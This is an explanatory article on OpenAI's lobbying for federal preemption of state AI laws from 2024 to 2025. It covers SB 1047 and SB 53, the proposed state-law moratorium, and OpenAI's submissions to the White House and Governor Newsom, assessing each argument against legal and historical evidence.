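# OpenAI's advocacy for federal preemption of US state AI laws

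## State AI laws and federal preemption before March 2025

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues that the United States should have one set of national rules for the most capable AI models (frontier models) instead of separate rules in each state. This would require preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The company made its case at length in August 2024, when California was about to pass an AI safety bill, and put it to the White House in March 2025. Nguyen (2025) observed in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* that there were effectively no federal AI laws at that point to replace state ones. The dispute has therefore always been partly about whether AI would be regulated at all before federal rules were in place, as well as who should regulate it.

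Much of the public argument has come from Chris Lehane, a former Democratic strategist who leads Global Affairs, the OpenAI team that deals with governments. He signed both of the company's main policy papers of early 2025.

### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and judges must apply it over conflicting state laws. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, explains how courts identify a conflict. A federal statute may name the state laws it displaces, which is called express preemption. A court may also infer preemption where federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave states no room, as in nuclear safety. It may do the same where nobody could obey both laws at once, or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In all these cases, the decision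 depends on what Congress intended. The Supreme Court has sometimes, but not consistently, presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless it makes that clear.

Preemption also varies in how much it restricts states. Duke University (2022) describes floor preemption as a set of federal minimum requirements with a savings clause, which protects stricter state laws. A federal ceiling prevents states from setting stricter requirements. For example, if Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within fifteen days, a floor would let California require reports within three, while under a ceiling California would have to persuade Congress to shorten the deadline. Both arrangements create a national standard, so a call for "a national standard" leaves open how much power the states would keep.

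According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of broad preemption usually cite the value of uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents argue that states can try different policies, that citizens have more say over a state government than over the federal one, and that state courts compensate injured people where federal rules leave gaps.

In *AI Federalism*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) argues that Congress has typically decided how it wants to regulate a technology before displacing state laws, and has then displaced only fairly narrow kinds. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut back its own rules in the same area, but states kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. Homes began using electricity in the 1880s, but Congress waited until 1935 to give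 federal regulators authority over the interstate and wholesale trade, leaving retail sales to the states. Bullock grants that moving early has some merit, since a bad state law can commit an industry to bad practices before anyone understands the technology.

An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, and Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a president generally cannot preempt state law by decree. Lehane (2025) acknowledged this in a footnote to the March 2025 submission to the White House, writing that preemption "will require an act of Congress."

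A president can tell the Justice Department to sue states that regulate AI, but the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, points out that such a suit has to rest on a federal statute or the Constitution, because the order itself gives no power to sue. The most common constitutional argument is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine courts use to strike down state laws that interfere with trade between states. Bullock doubts that it would work against the best-known AI laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive unless they deliberately favor local businesses over outsiders, and most AI safety laws don't do that. An older test lets a court strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, but a judge who applied it to an AI safety law would have to overrule the legislature's view of what safety is worth.

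A president can also direct agencies to develop new regulations. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, a briefing for Vermont's legislature, notes that a federal regulation can preempt state law even though an executive order cannot. Agencies, however, have only the powers that Congress has given them. An order can also direct agencies to withhold grants from states with AI laws the president opposes. Bullock thinks this is the threat most likely to change what states do, especially smaller states that need the funds. But the state's laws stay in force, and a rich state such as California can ignore the threat.

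### What the states had done by early 2025

Few states had enacted major AI laws. Colorado's 2024 law was the best known, and The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) describes it as apparently the first in the nation to address algorithmic discrimination. It deals with bias in AI systems that businesses and public bodies use for important decisions in areas such as hiring, education and banking. Because it regulates uses of AI, it affects many employers and banks that have never trained a model. Critics called it burdensome and hard to comply with, and Bullock notes that it built political support for broad federal preemption before it took effect.

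California was the most active state on AI legislation. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent to the governor at the end of the 2024 session. The first ones he signed dealt with issues like deepfake nudes, AI clones of celebrities and election tampering. No state yet had a law in force specifically on the safety of frontier models.

Lehane told the White House of "781 and counting" proposed AI bills, a figure he took from a press article of March 7, 2025. By about March 20, Nguyen reported 893 bills in 48 states, compared with 734 in all of 2024, citing the government relations firm MultiState. Both numbers can be right, because legislators file bills every day in the first months of the year and a two-week-old count is already too low. Trackers also define "AI-related" broadly, and some of the bills they count promote the technology. Nguyen's examples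 include bills on the use of AI in managing utilities during natural disasters, and one that encourages schools to use AI to search their libraries for objectionable content.

Most of the 781 state AI bills were never going to become law. A state bill normally has to get through committees, pass two chambers and win the governor's signature before the session ends, and it can fail at any of those points without being voted down. Bullock expected most AI bills to fail, and the vast majority of those that passed to put no meaningful burden on developers. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* suggested that preemption could eliminate all 781 "instantly", though most would have failed without it. OpenAI (2025) had become more careful by August 2025, when it warned of a patchwork (its word for many differing state laws that bind the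 same company) made up of "some subset" of the 1,000 bills then moving.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told Nguyen that he had never heard of another policy area with 800 bills in the first 70 days of a year. That volume strongly suggests that state legislators were eager to act, but it is weak evidence of a patchwork, which would consist of enacted laws that place conflicting demands on the same company. There were no such laws on frontier safety.

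### SB 1047 and OpenAI's letter

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, came close to becoming law. Both chambers passed it in the last days of August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of such models.

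The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have given legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

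The attorney general could sue. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

Wiener's bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and it directed developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. The institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, is the government's AI testing body. It is part of the Commerce Department, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). In this period it tested models by agreement with their developers and could not compel them to take part.

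The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for California's SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. The industry was divided over the bill, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among its opponents and Elon Musk and OpenAI's rival Anthropic as cautious supporters.

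On August 21, a week before the final votes, OpenAI sent Wiener a letter objecting to the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company supported the aim of safe development but that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government "rather than a patchwork of state laws" (OpenAI, 2024). His main reason was national security. He argued that federal agencies hold the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that states would dilute it by competing with them for scarce specialists. He added that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who warned that firms might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state.

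The point about expertise is serious, but it assumes a federal regulator, and Kwon could not name one with binding powers over frontier models. He listed voluntary commitments, an executive order by President Biden and several bills in Congress. President Trump has since rolled back the order, and Nguyen reports that a bipartisan bill to write the AI Safety Institute into law gained momentum but failed to pass. The California bill would have applied to any frontier lab that did business in the state, even one that moved its headquarters to Texas, which weakens the worry about departures. This reach also helps explain why OpenAI cared so much, since one large state could in practice have set the rules for every frontier lab in the country.

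Kwon wrote that states could still legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and could help build data centers and power plants. He asked California to hold back but did not ask Congress to override state laws.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, as OpenAI wanted, but mostly for different reasons. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, that the public could get a false sense of security, and that the bill's strict standards would apply to a large model's most basic functions. Taken at face value, these objections support a different state law, one that looks at where people use AI. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's central argument, which concerned who should regulate AI. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in the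 national security side of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

### From federal licensing to a voluntary bargain

OpenAI had for some time wanted the federal government to take charge of AI regulation, but it had once asked for a much larger federal role. On May 16, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside an IBM executive and the AI critic Gary Marcus (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman told the senators that government intervention would be critical and proposed a US or global agency for AI (The Christian Science Monitor, 2023, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*). The agency would license the most powerful systems and could revoke those licenses. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, contrasted Altman's many pleas for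 regulation with the company's later request for protection from state bills, and concluded that times had changed.

OpenAI's position had changed, though the earlier and later positions do not strictly contradict each other. Congress could create a federal agency to license models and either let states add their own rules or bar them from doing so. The larger change was in the federal requirements OpenAI proposed for companies like itself.

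On January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office, Lehane signed OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025). It called for a "defined, voluntary pathway" for developers to work with the government to design evaluations, test models and exchange information. "In return", participating developers would receive preemption from state rules on the kinds of risk that the national security agencies handled. This was the outline of the offer that OpenAI made to the White House two months later.

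The Blueprint defends this with the history of the car. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 held back its early motor industry by requiring a person to walk ahead of each vehicle. The US government, according to OpenAI, removed obstacles for its own carmakers, partly "by preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules". The analogy only partly supports OpenAI's position, because although federal law governs the safety of car design, states still license drivers and set speed limits, and the federal safety standards are compulsory.

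OpenAI's announcement of the Blueprint was blunter than the passage on testing. OpenAI (2025) said in the announcement that rules for AI should apply nationwide "rather than in a patchwork of state-by-state regulations", and did not limit this to security risks. The Blueprint itself gives the states "a vital role" and uses the old description of them as laboratories of democracy. Opponents of preemption use that phrase to mean that states can experiment with laws, but the Blueprint calls on states to support experiments with AI in areas like education and healthcare, and to help their own developers grow. The Blueprint does not repeat Kwon's invitation to legislate on hiring bias and deepfakes, although the preemption that OpenAI asked for would not have affected such laws.

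On frontier safety, OpenAI's proposal required less of developers than SB 1047 would have. The bill would have imposed duties on every developer above a certain size, enforced through audits and penalties. OpenAI proposed voluntary tests, and the passage offering preemption in return does not specify what would happen to a company that did badly on them.

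## March 2025: the proposal to the White House

Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to write a plan to keep the United States ahead in AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas and received more than 8,700 replies, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. OpenAI sent its reply on March 13. Lehane signed it and put preemption first, ahead of export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's use of AI. The preemption chapter is little more than a page long.

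### What companies would give and get

Lehane (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government. A company that joined would deal with a single office, which he called a "front door", instead of approaching each security and economic agency separately. The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a rebuilt US AI Safety Institute.

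Through this office the company would share what it had learned about its models and, "where appropriate", give officials access to them. The government could then test models at secure federal sites and compare American AI with that of rival countries. It could also check foreign models for back doors and coordinate technical standards for protecting frontier models against national security risks.

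In return, officials would give the company classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and Chinese espionage. They would make it easier for the company to win government contracts, including national security work, and would protect any information it shared. The company would also receive "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

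Lehane did not specify how much access a company had to give, at what stage of a model's development, or what officials could do if a test went badly. OpenAI and most of the other top AI firms had already volunteered for the testing under President Biden, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, so the government would have been granting preemption in return for something it had been getting without it. OpenAI could fairly answer that a promise made to one administration may not outlast it, and that companies need a reason to stay in a permanent program. The institute was also poorly equipped to do the testing, because the new administration had just gutted it through mass firings, as Meyer reported.

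Lehane described the incentive more bluntly in an interview published by Insurance Journal (2025). He argued that part of the reward for working with the institute should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he said would be nowhere near as good as what the federal government could do. Like Kwon's 2024 letter, his argument relied on a federal system that did not exist, and OpenAI was not proposing binding rules to create one.

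In Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), Lehane said that state laws assume "AI is like social media". OpenAI thinks of it as closer to electricity, which other systems depend on. The comparison is awkward for someone who wants the states to step back because, according to Bullock, cities regulated the power industry first and states took over the main role from 1907, nearly three decades before Congress intervened.

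### The 781 bills and the narrower request

Lehane began the chapter by offering the government access in exchange for "relief" from all 781 AI bills then pending in the states, but he then requested a much narrower preemption. It would have covered only state rules on frontier model security, and only for companies that took part. State laws on deepfakes, hiring or therapy chatbots would have stayed in force for everyone. A frontier developer that declined to join would still have had to obey state safety laws that its participating competitors could ignore.

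Very few state bills were of the kind OpenAI wanted to preempt. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, identified 210 bills from 2025 that could affect how private companies build or use AI. It classed 2.9 percent as bills on frontier or foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built) and another 5.4 percent as "AI safety" bills, a category that includes safety testing and whistleblower protection. Even if all of these had dealt with frontier model security, there would have been only about twenty. The report also sorted a broader list of 1,033 bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures and found that about 70 percent placed no obligation on industry.

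Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the bills himself for *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*. He counted more generously, but wrote that he would be surprised if more than about 40 a year mattered to frontier development.

Some of Lehane's wording was broader than this. He wanted the government to "guarantee" that state legislation would not undermine America's lead in AI, and the word "including" implies that the liability protections would go beyond preemption. In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the chapter as a request for exemption from all liability and called it legally incoherent. Lehane asked for less than that, but he didn't specify the limits of the protection.

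Lehane acknowledges in footnote 5 that preempting any state law, existing or future, requires an act of Congress. This was a large practical difficulty. The White House could open the front door, share intelligence and speed up contracts on its own authority, but it could not deliver preemption, the benefit Lehane emphasized in his interviews.

Google (2025) made a similar request in its reply to the White House the same day, calling for federal legislation to preempt state laws that affect frontier models and for a national approach to privacy. It did not make preemption conditional on joining a voluntary program. Meyer reported that Google was open to federal rules on specific uses of AI, as long as developers were not held responsible for other people's misuse.

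### Testing the case against a patchwork

OpenAI made three arguments against leaving AI to the states, and they are of uneven strength.

One argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many state laws at once. Lehane wrote that the patchwork "risks bogging down innovation" but gave no estimate of the cost. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who supported the request in Bloomberg Government, argued that a company could face 50 safety standards, each with its own reporting rules and agency. This would be a real burden, since even laws with the same purpose can use different definitions and deadlines, all of which a company would have to track.

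However, little of this had happened even by the end of 2025. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that dealt with AI in some way. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, placed specific requirements on those who develop or deploy AI. Many of the rest funded research and training or banned malicious deepfakes, and AI companies don't need a separate compliance team in each state to handle such laws.

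The cost would also have fallen on companies that could easily afford it. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, argues that compliance is "a rounding error" for frontier developers and says he has seen no systematic evidence of state AI laws slowing innovation. He gives no cost figures either, and most of the laws are too new to have produced much evidence. Still, Congress would be overriding the states based on a prediction that their laws will slow innovation.

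Lehane's second argument was that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so each new law would give Chinese developers an advantage. OpenAI repeated the point in its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, writing that Chinese companies "aren't likely to abide by US state laws".

State laws are harder to enforce against Chinese labs, which can post a model online for Americans to download without having staff or assets in California for a court to reach. Mowshowitz accepts this, but notes that every industry could use the same reasoning to escape every rule. The argument also applies equally to federal law, which a Chinese lab could ignore too. It is a reason to keep the burden on American developers light, whether the states or the federal government impose it. It applies poorly to laws on the use of AI, such as Colorado's,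 which covers a bank's lending model whether the developer is American or Chinese.

Lehane added that some state bills copied the European Union's AI regulation. Gluck and colleagues report that civil society groups dispute this, saying that even broad proposals such as Colorado's are much narrower than the EU law and share mainly its definitions and structure. Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told Nguyen that AI labs and almost everyone else lobbying in Washington at the time had the sense that "China is a good way to get people to pay attention."

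Third, Lehane argued that preemption would help "AI companies of all sizes", and he asked for a start-up "sandbox", usually a program that lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. Legal complexity is harder on small companies, which may have no lawyers on staff. But laws of the kind OpenAI wanted to preempt, such as SB 1047 with its $100 million threshold, would hardly have affected them. Most state laws that do affect start-ups regulate particular uses of AI, and Lehane's specific request would have left those laws in place.

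These laws were also becoming less demanding. Gluck and colleagues found that state legislators in 2025 moved away from requirements such as formal impact assessments and toward simple disclosure, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Start-ups could still have gained indirectly from preemption if strict frontier laws would otherwise have raised the price of the models they build on or kept those models off the market, but Lehane did not make that argument.

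### Preemption without federal rules

Ball supports preemption in principle, but he told Nguyen that OpenAI's version "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen explained that the problem was the plan's lack of a national framework to replace the state laws. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment. Its best answer is probably that the partnership would have produced technical standards for frontier models. But companies could have ignored the standards by staying out of the partnership, and the proposal did not require participants to meet them.

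Ball, who was worried about state overregulation, later drafted his own bill and presented it in *Be It Enacted*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The bill would bar states for three years from passing laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. In return, it would impose binding federal duties. Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks, and companies with widely used models would have to publish how they intend those models to behave. People harmed by AI could still sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law, whereas OpenAI had asked for liability protection.

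*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, examines how Congress handled preemption for earlier technologies and industries. It finds that Congress typically replaces preempted state laws with a federal rule, and tends to act after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are entrenched.

Car emissions followed this pattern. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that it was a special case other states need not copy. They called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own rules. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965. In 1967 it preempted state standards but let California seek permission to keep its own.

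Food manufacturers likewise asked Congress to preempt state labeling laws in the late 1980s, when many states were considering them. The first Bush administration was skeptical, and state leaders feared weak federal rules. The parties reached a deal after legislators wrote strict national rules and let the states enforce them.

On this evidence, OpenAI was right to focus on model development. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation is strongest there, because developers sell the same models nationwide and the gravest risks call for national security expertise. But in September 2025 they judged that conflict between state laws on model development was still "plausible, but unrealized". OpenAI had therefore asked for preemption earlier than Congress has usually acted, and without the federal rules that usually come with it.

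Supporters of early preemption can reply that today's Congress is too divided to legislate quickly if it waits for a crisis. The Carnegie study includes one example of Congress acting quickly. President Obama signed a national standard for labeling genetically modified food less than a month after Vermont's labeling law took effect, replacing it with a much weaker requirement. However, that was in 2016, and the food industry had already been fighting Vermont's law for two years.

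The proposal also has a constitutional problem. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private parties. It is unclear whether a voluntary program would qualify. Congress might meet this requirement by giving participants a federal right to operate free of certain state laws, but OpenAI did not work through the question.

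### Are differing state laws useful experiments?

Some opponents of preemption think that variety among state laws is valuable in itself. Weinberg argues that AI is too large and fast-moving for one legislature, and that independent bodies will come up with ideas a single regulator would miss. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares frontier AI bills and finds some support for this. The newer bills it examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all omit SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which was one of that bill's most disputed provisions. Legislators had apparently learned from SB 1047 even though it failed and no developer ever had to comply with it.

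In the Yale Journal on Regulation, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier gives the best reply. A farmer can build special pig pens for the Californian market, but an AI developer cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. If California changes how a company trains its model, people in every other state get the changed model too, so the experiment isn't confined to the voters who chose it. This is a serious objection to state rules on training, but a much weaker one to a law that makes developers publish a safety plan or report accidents, because a company can do both without altering the model.

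## May to December 2025: the moratorium, California and the executive order

Altman argued for one national standard before Congress on May 8, 2025, eight weeks after OpenAI sent its proposal to the White House. He appeared with executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, officially recorded in *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked him how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. Altman said it would be "quite bad", and that he found it hard to imagine how OpenAI would "comply with 50 different sets of regulation". He said a single federal framework "that is light touch" seemed "important and fine".

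Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would back a "10-year learning period" in which states could not bring in comprehensive AI rules, or else some kind of federal preemption. Altman answered that he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Of the two policies, he endorsed only federal preemption, which he had already been asking for.

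Altman was much warier of regulation than he had been in 2023. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He told Cruz that a heavy-handed European-style system of prior government approval would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models, also a form of prior approval. In written answers after the hearing, he called OpenAI's work with the US AI Safety Institute a good model for a voluntary partnership. He did not name any duty that his single federal framework should impose on developers.

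### The moratorium in Congress

Cruz's "learning period" was already being written into legislation. On May 13, five days after the hearing, a House committee approved a moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute.

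The moratorium would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the text quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. The House passed the bill containing it on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. By then, drafters had added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

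States could still have passed AI laws, but they would have had little reason to pass laws they couldn't enforce. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, listed some of what the moratorium would have suspended, including Colorado's discrimination law, the right to opt out of automated profiling under 17 states' privacy laws, lawsuits by victims of sexually explicit deepfakes, and rules on how state agencies buy AI. Maria Cantwell was the committee's senior Democrat and a leading opponent of the moratorium, so she had an incentive to read the text broadly, but the wording was broad.

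The moratorium went far beyond OpenAI's March request, which covered only state rules on frontier model security and only companies that joined a federal partnership. It would have covered every company and required nothing in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became one of its main supporters in the House, had warned in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing", Obsolete reports.

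In the Senate, the moratorium had to fit the rules of budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes but requires every provision to be mainly about the budget. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to a $42.5 billion federal program that helps states extend broadband to places without it. After several revisions, the terms applied to states that took a share of $500 million in new broadband money. A state that took the new money and then enforced its AI laws could lose its share of the whole program.

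Cruz had changed the moratorium from a ban into a condition for receiving broadband money, which made it less effective at preventing a patchwork of state laws. Obsolete compared Montana and New York, which were due similar amounts from the broadband program. Montana's allocation equaled 22 percent of its state budget, and New York's equaled 0.3 percent. Poor and rural states, which were less likely to regulate AI anyway, would have found the money hardest to refuse. California and New York, whose frontier safety bills worried developers most, could have turned it down and kept their laws.

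Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the term to five years and exempted some laws, including those on children's online safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Obsolete cites an analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI doubted that the exemptions would protect the laws they were written for. The deal collapsed during the final round of amendments. On July 1, Blackburn, Cantwell and two other senators moved to strike the moratorium, and the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

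The 99-1 margin exaggerates senators' opposition to preemption. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz, who had steered it through the Senate, voted to remove it. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let Congress work on a national framework. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep pursuing preemption.

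### Did OpenAI support the moratorium?

OpenAI's executives argued against a patchwork of state AI laws while the Senate was debating the bill. In late June, about a week before the vote, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the "current patchwork approach to regulating AI isn't working" and would get worse. That week, at a live recording of the podcast Hard Fork, Altman said that state-by-state rules "would probably be a real mess", though he also favored some adaptive regulation of the most serious risks. *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) quotes both executives.

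Neither statement endorses the bill. Bellan and Zeff list Altman among those in favor of the moratorium, but the remarks they quote concern the patchwork of state laws in general. Readers could still reasonably have taken Lehane's post as support, since the moratorium was the only preemption measure close to becoming law that week. Bellan and Zeff asked Lehane and his colleagues to name a current state law that had hindered OpenAI's work or delayed a model, and reported no answer.

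Ben Rossen, OpenAI's associate general counsel for AI policy, called the moratorium "fascinating" at a policy retreat, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. He said companies had found differing state privacy laws "manageable" because the laws share concepts and provisions, but that a patchwork of rules for frontier models would be "really damaging". By this reasoning, states could regulate frontier models without much harm if their laws were similar enough, and a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI laws was more than OpenAI needed.

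OpenAI clearly promoted the main argument for the moratorium, but accounts of its lobbying are mixed and do not establish that it lobbied for the bill. TechNet, a trade group that counts OpenAI as a member, had asked the White House for a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until national standards were in place. Its request was narrower than the House text, and Anthropic was also a member, so membership reveals little about a company's own view. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium, but OpenAI is not among the companies listed. Speaking anonymously, a consultant to the moratorium's opponents described OpenAI's lobbying as "pretty tame", while an industry lobbyist, also anonymous, claimed that the big companies all wanted the ban but were reluctant to ask for it.

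Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed the moratorium in a New York Times opinion piece, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He argued that if Congress blocked the states without a plan of its own, the country would have neither state laws nor a national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers to disclose their practices and what their models can do.

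Altman and Amodei both argued from the speed of AI progress. Altman worried that if legislators spent three years writing detailed rules, the technology would move on before they finished. That is a good reason to avoid detailed rules but a weak case for a ten-year ban, which would also have committed the country to a policy chosen before anyone knew what the technology would do. Supporters could reply that Congress was free to end the moratorium early, but it would have had less reason to once companies no longer faced state laws they wanted to replace.

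Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that sponsors state AI safety bills, told Bellan and Zeff that he would be excited by strong federal safety legislation that preempted the states, but that the moratorium removed "all leverage" for getting companies to negotiate. The carmakers' late shift to supporting national emissions standards is evidence for his argument.

### What the White House adopted

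Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), for which OpenAI had submitted its March proposal. The plan did not call for preemption or offer companies relief from state law in return for testing. It told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit funding where state rules might make the money less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work.

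Under the plan, states could still pass "prudent laws" if these did not restrict innovation too heavily. The plan did not define "prudent" or "burdensome", so a state legislator could not tell which term would apply to a frontier safety bill.

The plan came closer to meeting OpenAI's smaller requests. It backed sandboxes where start-ups and established companies could test AI tools, and it directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Thousands of others had also submitted ideas, so the overlap does not show that OpenAI was responsible for either measure.

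### The letter to Governor Newsom

With Congress unwilling to override the states, OpenAI asked California to limit its own law. The legislature was then considering SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. It dropped the most disputed parts of the earlier bill and concentrated on transparency. As enacted, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

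On August 11, Lehane wrote to Newsom without naming the bill. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's code of practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The EU code sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under EU law.

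OpenAI had already committed to both steps. It had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it had agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models for capabilities relevant to national security. Under its own proposal, OpenAI would therefore have complied with California's frontier rules without doing anything new.

Lehane's best argument was that a company should not have to prove the same thing to several governments. OpenAI has to follow EU law to sell its products in Europe, and having to write a nearly identical safety document in a different format for California would make nobody safer. He also pointed out that federal testers can draw on classified information and national security expertise that a state lacks. That advantage applies to testing models, which SB 53 did not require California to do. The law required developers to tell the public how they manage the risks,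 and they can do that without access to classified information.

The larger problem is that Lehane tied compliance to signing. A developer could sign the EU code, break it, and still count as compliant in California, whose officials would have no power to enforce a European commitment. An agreement with CAISI would have been an even weaker substitute, because it was voluntary and CAISI could not order a company to fix a dangerous model. Both options also offered the public less than SB 53 did. The EU code calls for publishing summaries of safety documents only where necessary to assess or reduce risks, and a testing agreement with CAISI does not require a company to publish its safety plan. California could have dealt with these gaps by accepting a European document as proof that a developer had met a particular duty while keeping its power to enforce that duty, but Lehane asked for much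 more.

His use of the EU code was also surprising. In March he had complained to the White House that some state bills copied European regulation, but now he was recommending a European framework to California as one of the "global standards being adopted by the leading democracies". The two positions are compatible if OpenAI's main concern was having to satisfy several regulators at once, but they make it harder to believe that European-style rules were themselves the threat.

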